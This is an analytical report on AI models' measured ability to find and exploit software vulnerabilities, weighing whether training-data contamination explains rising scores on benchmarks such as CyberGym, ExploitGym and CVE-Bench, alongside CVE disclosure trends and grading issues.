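| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Windows suits this test because Microsoft normally releases the patch and the advisory on the same day, which avoids the problems with dating open-source fixes. Anthropic was testing its own models, but the grader reran each exploit on a fresh machine and checked that the attacker's account had gained full privileges.

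The same team tested 18 patches for the JavaScript engine in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview wrote PoCs for 14 of the patched flaws and exploits for 8, while Opus 4.8 wrote PoCs for 11 and exploits for 2. These exploits worked against the engine on its own, without the browser's other defences. The researchers do not say whether the Firefox fixes came after the models' cutoffs. They probably did, at least for Mythos Preview, because most of the fixes became public only a few weeks before the browser releases of February and March 2026.

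This kind of test gives a success rate, which a list of discoveries does not. Mythos Preview gained full control with 8 of the 21 Windows flaws (38%, with a 95% interval of about 21% to 59%). The rate covers only exploitation, because the model could already tell from the patch where to look.

### Why discoveries give no success rate

A benchmark score is the share of tasks solved. A search for zero-days gives only a count, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the code contains. CyberGym's search found 25 new vulnerabilities in 431 projects, which could be most of the vulnerabilities in those projects or a small fraction of them.

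The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of the total. GPT-5 found 4 of the 7 bugs that GPT-4.1 found. If those 7 were typical of all the bugs, GPT-5's 22 finds would also be about four sevenths of the total:

total ≈ 22 ÷ (4/7) = 38.5

Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Here the estimate is almost certainly too low, because both models tend to find the easier bugs, which makes the overlap larger than it would be for typical bugs. In the Windows study, the 110 findings that still worked in September came from 70 distinct flaws, and only 16 of these appeared in more than one model's results, which suggests that many more remain to be found.

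Later fixes can serve as a partial answer key. Together, the seven models found 58 of the 228 Windows vulnerabilities that Microsoft went on to fix (25%), and GPT-6 Sol alone found 37 (16%). These success rates cover only the vulnerabilities that Microsoft had fixed by September, so they exclude any other bugs in the code, including the 70 flaws just mentioned.

Models can still be compared if they search the same code with the same number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level severity scale. Mythos Preview reached the top level, full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third level once and never went higher.

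A list of successes also doesn't show how many reports were wrong. Schneier on Security argues that nobody can tell whether Anthropic's examples are typical without knowing the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output. According to flyingpenguin's *Still No Evidence Mythos Better at Security Than Self-hosted LLMs*, an organisation with access to Mythos Preview sent five "confirmed" vulnerabilities to the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and they accepted only one, of low severity. This is a hostile account of a single report. In the Windows study, where every claim needed a working crash, the graders rejected 58 of 334 reports (17%).

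The number of vulnerabilities found also rises with the search budget. Finding the OpenBSD bug took about a thousand runs, which cost nearly $20,000 in total. Developers publicise their successes far more than their failed searches.

### The rise in disclosed vulnerabilities

The CVE catalogue gives a wider view that does not depend on any one developer's examples. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts the records published each month:

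| Month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March | 3,993 | 5,923 |
| June | 3,672 | 7,815 |
| September | 4,312 | 14,922 |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 |

November 2025 was an unusually quiet month, but the total for November 2026 is still more than four times the 2025 monthly average of about 4,000. Around mid-2026, forecasters at FIRST, an international association of security teams, predicted that the year would bring roughly 66,000 CVEs, more than 46% above their original forecast, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). By Epoch's figures, the year's count passed that number in September and reached about 106,000 by the end of November.

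The rise also appears in serious vulnerabilities published by well-known organisations. Epoch AI separately counted high-severity and critical vulnerabilities from 21 such organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. They published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Before the announcement of Mythos Preview, the highest monthly total was about 490.

Recall of published answers cannot explain a large number of new records of real, previously unreported flaws. But the counts do not measure the models' skill, because a record does not have to include how the flaw was found. Epoch AI thinks that easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the increase, but notes that more people are also looking for bugs. FIRST's forecasters attribute the increase to changes in reporting as well as AI. Such changes can be large. For example, after the Linux project gained the right to issue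 its own CVE numbers in February 2024, it assigned them to thousands of bug fixes. The monthly figures also count records by publication date, which can be much later than the discovery.

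## How much of the rise in scores contamination can explain

Scores on published vulnerabilities have climbed about as steeply as the CVE counts have. The best results in the 2025 CyberGym paper were around 20%. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 83.1% on the benchmark.

| Model | CyberGym score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | 17.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning, 300 tasks | 22.0% |
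| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |

Wang and colleagues, who built CyberGym, reported the first two scores. Anthropic later gave its models one attempt at each of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives the exact scores for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists the scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

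Part of the rise from 22% to 51% is probably unrelated to the models' training data. Different teams ran the tests, and the amount of reasoning a model does can greatly affect its score. More reasoning alone raised GPT-5's score from 7.7% to 22.0%, with no change in its training data.

### Why newer models may recall more

Newer models usually have later cutoffs, so their training data includes vulnerabilities published after the older models' cutoffs. It may also contain more copies of the older patches and more articles about them. Newer models may be larger too, and in the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, larger models gained more from the same number of copies. A 2026 model could therefore use a patch that a 2025 model had barely memorized.

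Developers have also started to train models on security tasks, and some of those tasks may come from the same public bug reports as CyberGym. The CyberGym benchmark has been public since June 2025, so a developer could train a model on nearly the exact test, even by accident.

Anthropic's model card for Mythos Preview describes efforts to limit contamination with benchmark test sets, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. A developer can filter out copies of a benchmark fairly easily, but the patches behind CyberGym are much harder to filter out because they are part of the ordinary history of 188 software projects, and coding models learn from that kind of data.

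### The 2025 models had already seen most of the flaws

Later training cutoffs can account for only a little of the rise. When GPT-5's training data ended, 1,394 of the 1,507 CyberGym vulnerabilities (92.5%) were already public, yet the model failed 78% of the tasks it tried with high reasoning. If an equally skilled successor had also been trained on information about the other 7.5%, and this let it solve every one of those tasks that GPT-5 had failed, its score would be only about six points higher.

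Contamination can explain more than that only if newer models gain more from the same material. In the inflation formula, this means a higher *r*, the chance that exposure turns a failure into a success. The table shows how much of Mythos Preview's score would depend on exposure at different values of *r*. It assumes that Mythos Preview was exposed to every task and that GPT-5 gained nothing from exposure, which makes the share due to contamination as large as possible.

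| *r* | Mythos Preview's score without exposure | Points due to exposure | Share of the 61-point rise since GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 81.2% | 1.9 | 3% |
| 0.25 | 77.5% | 5.6 | 9% |
| 0.50 | 66.2% | 16.9 | 28% |
| 0.75 | 32.4% | 50.7 | 83% |

Contamination could explain the whole rise only if *r* were about 0.78. Singh measured values from 0.04 to 0.14, and the counts from Wu and colleagues imply 0.09 to 0.19. The test with disguised software gave 0.25, which includes the benefit of knowing the product. With values in this range, contamination explains less than a tenth of the rise.

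But none of those estimates comes from a model that had trained heavily on the test's own tasks. In the mathematics experiments, training on about 100 copies of the test was enough to raise scores to the maximum. If a developer had trained a model that heavily on CyberGym, *r* could be far above 0.25, and we could not tell from the scores alone. Better evidence comes from tests in which remembering CyberGym's answers would not help.

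### Exploits that few people have published

Most of the 520 tasks on ordinary programs in ExploitGym (Wang et al.) come from CyberGym, but the agent starts with the proof of concept, which is the answer to the CyberGym task. ExploitGym gave each agent two hours per task with the usual defences switched off, then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) | Still successful with defences on |
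|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6, but its CyberGym score was only a quarter higher. If recall of published answers were the main cause of the progress, one would expect the bigger improvement on CyberGym, where the answers are easier to find.

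The kernel tasks are the most likely to involve recall, because some have public exploits and detailed write-ups. Leaving them out hardly changes the comparison between the two Claude models, which becomes 145 successes against 14. The exclusion matters more for GPT-5.5, because almost a fifth of its successes were on kernel tasks.

The V8 results are more ambiguous. Agents did better on flaws that people had reported than on flaws that Google's automated tools had found. Wang and colleagues point out that people tend to report more serious flaws, which are easier to exploit. But people also write longer reports, so a model may have memorized more about these flaws.

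The length of successful runs also suggests that the models were developing exploits rather than recalling them. Mythos Preview's successful runs averaged 55 minutes and about 225 model calls. In a longer test with a six-hour limit, it was still finding new exploits after two hours, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. An agent that remembered a complete exploit would usually finish sooner, although it might need time to adapt it to the target.

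The conditions were not quite equal. Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, and only a Claude-based judge checked the exploits from the two models that Anthropic had helped to test. In the validation sample, that judge wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. Errors of this size could not produce a tenfold difference. A model's behaviour can also matter a lot. Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, and it often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped.

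#### Firefox flaws that were still secret

Anthropic also compared Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. According to Carlini and colleagues, Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another 29 attempts, Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers, a large step towards an exploit.

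The dates make recall unlikely. Mozilla patched all the flaws with the release of Firefox 148 in February 2026, and Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview internally by 24 February. A patch commit could have reached the training data in the final few weeks, but it is very unlikely that anyone had published an exploit in time.

Anthropic had private material, including its own bug reports and the records of Opus 4.6's attempts, only two of which succeeded. Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these abilities. This material could have leaked into the training data, but that would not easily explain 181 exploits.

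The result is a limited measure of skill. It counts successful attempts, so a few easily exploited flaws could account for many of the 181, and the target was a test program that imitates part of Firefox without the browser's other defences. But both models faced the same flaws and target, so the rise from 2 to 181 is strong evidence of a real improvement in writing exploits. The test on 21 newly patched Windows flaws, in which only Mythos Preview gained full control of the machine, is further evidence of this.

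Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* provides similar evidence from outside Anthropic. It describes CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage attacks on which every publicly tested model scored 0% at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026. A remembered exploit may help with one stage of such an attack, but the agent still has to connect the stages.

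These tests show that models became much better at attacking software when no answers had been published. Contamination could still explain some of the gain on CyberGym, because a model can improve at writing exploits and remember more old bugs at the same time.

### A model trained without attack material

If a developer could remove all the published vulnerabilities from a model's training data and train the model again, the difference in scores would measure contamination directly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, did something related before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights for anyone to download by 4 November.

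| Model | Moonshot's exploit test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, version trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |

The test described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run its own code with the usual defences switched on.

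The 9.5-point drop does not isolate the effect of contamination. Moonshot removed security data from both mid-training, in which a model reads more text after its main training, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The model therefore lost explanations of general methods and a lot of practice, as well as any facts about particular flaws, so it would probably do worse even on flaws that nobody had written about.

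Recall could also account for more than 9.5 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on K3, and Moonshot kept the general coding tasks, so the model may still have memorized patches from K3's main training or from ordinary code. But for any test vulnerabilities that became public after the training data ended, there was no published answer to memorize, with or without the cuts.

The test also appears to be small. All three scores fit a set of 21 tasks, with 7, 19 and 17 solved. The 85.7% that Moonshot measured for a rival model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also fits, with 18 solved. If there were 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the removal, which could easily be chance. The rise from 7 to 17 would be much harder to explain by chance (*p* ≈ 0.004 by Fisher's exact test).

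The larger rise is the more useful result here, because the released model solved 48 percentage points more than K3 even though its added training left out the attack material. According to Maier, the two models differ mainly in the training that Moonshot added after the main stage, so they should have memorized older published flaws to a similar extent. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better general coding and problem-solving.

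### Errors from grading and test conditions

Contamination is only one source of error in benchmark scores, and others can be larger. On the web CVE-Bench, for example, the best agents in the benchmark's 2025 paper succeeded on 13% of the tasks. In later CAISI tests published by NIST, Claude Opus 4 scored 66.7% and GPT-5 scored 65.6%.

The apparent fivefold improvement is hard to interpret because the same model can get very different scores on CVE-Bench. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 36.7% in CAISI's tests. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it in a simple agent program and got 16.9% with the description and 13.0% without it. Even when they counted a task as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, it reached only 27.5% with the description. The training data was presumably the same in both studies, so contamination is a poor explanation for the gap. The agent program, the limits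 on its work and the version of the benchmark are more likely causes.

Fan and colleagues also built an agent that rewrites its own instructions and tools after each failure. In the "zero-day setting", this raised Kimi K2.5's score from 20.0% to 37.5%, a gain of seven of the 40 tasks, without changing the model's weights. Both scores were measured with up to 16 attempts.

Their results are also weak evidence that Kimi K2.5 could not recall the public records from the websites alone. With 16 ordinary attempts, it solved 37.5% of the tasks with the description and 20.0% without it. The description would have added little if the model had been able to recall the records.

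Grading errors can also raise scores, as when GPT-4o got credit for flooding a server with data. On a 40-task test, each such error adds 2.5 percentage points.

#### How instructions change patching scores

Le and colleagues tested how conditions affect scores on 112 real bugs, changing one condition at a time. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 either received instructions for building and testing each project or had to work them out. On the 25 C and C++ bugs, the instructions raised the share of patches that stopped the crash from 72% to 92%. That is a difference of only five bugs, and scores changed little in Go and Rust, where most projects build in the same way. Over all 112 bugs, the score rose by less than four points.

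Readable PoCs had an even larger effect. On the 62 Go bugs, showing the model a PoC written as source code raised its score from 69.4% to 95.2%. On the C and C++ bugs, a PoC supplied as a data file made no difference. Two benchmarks that both provide a PoC may therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

Some test conditions make agents look worse than they are. In one case, the agent program Claude Code asked a second model whether each command was safe, but the researchers' system did not pass on these requests. Every command therefore waited about 120 seconds, which used up the time on large projects. In another case, an agent correctly fixed a flaw in the web framework Fiber and added its own test. The developers' test changed the same lines as the agent's, so the grader could not install it and counted the fix as a failure. Such conflicts affected up to 32% of the cases in a full run.

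Such problems appear to be common. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a review of 13 benchmarks and datasets. Each of the five built for AI agents left at least one of the nine problems on the researchers' list unaddressed.

With the conditions held fixed, the gains between models were smaller than some of these effects. The share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 77.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 84.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 90.2% for Opus 4.7. The share that passed the developers' own tests rose from 43.8% to 48.2% and 60.7%. The second measure gained 16.9 points and the first gained 12.5, although Le and colleagues write that the second improved more slowly.

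Scores on the developers' tests may have risen faster because newer models are better at inferring what a project's developers want, or because they have memorized more of the official patches, which pass these tests by design. Le and colleagues did not separate the bugs into those from before and after each model's training cutoff, so their figures fit either explanation.

### Rank, score and rate of progress

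How much contamination matters depends on what someone wants to learn from the benchmark. Inflated scores overstate what models can do, but they can still rank the models correctly or show the rate of progress fairly accurately.

Contamination changes the order of two models only if it raises the weaker model's score more than the stronger one's, by a margin larger than the true gap between them. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 on CyberGym by 1.3 points, or about 20 tasks. Contamination could produce or reverse a lead of that size if one model had memorized slightly more old bugs than the other. It is much less likely to explain Mythos Preview's 16.5-point lead over Opus 4.6. For two equally skilled models to end up that far apart, exposure would have to turn about half of one model's failures into successes and none of the other's.

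Absolute scores are less reliable. If *r* is between 0.10 and 0.25, Mythos Preview would have scored about 77% to 81% on equally difficult flaws it had never read about. That is still very high, but it would apply only to famous open-source projects, with a description of the flaw in the prompt. For anyone estimating how the model would do on a company's private code, the unfamiliar code and the missing description are at least as much of a concern as contamination.

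Contamination inflates the measured rate of progress only if its effect on scores grows over time. If exposure added five points to every model's score, the rise from one model to the next would stay the same. But if it added nothing in 2025 and five points in 2026, it would add five points to the apparent improvement. More than 90% of CyberGym tasks were already exposed for the 2025 models, so that share could hardly grow. Any growth in the effect would therefore have to come from better recall or from training on similar tasks.

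The ceiling at 100% has the opposite effect, because large gains in skill produce only small gains in score once a model solves most tasks. Epoch AI found that several benchmarks with scores near the maximum did not show how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Some early comparisons also missed this gap because they used a weaker version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, CyberGym scores rose by a quarter while successes on ExploitGym rose tenfold. For the strongest models, CyberGym may therefore understate recent progress in writing exploits, even if contamination has inflated its scores.
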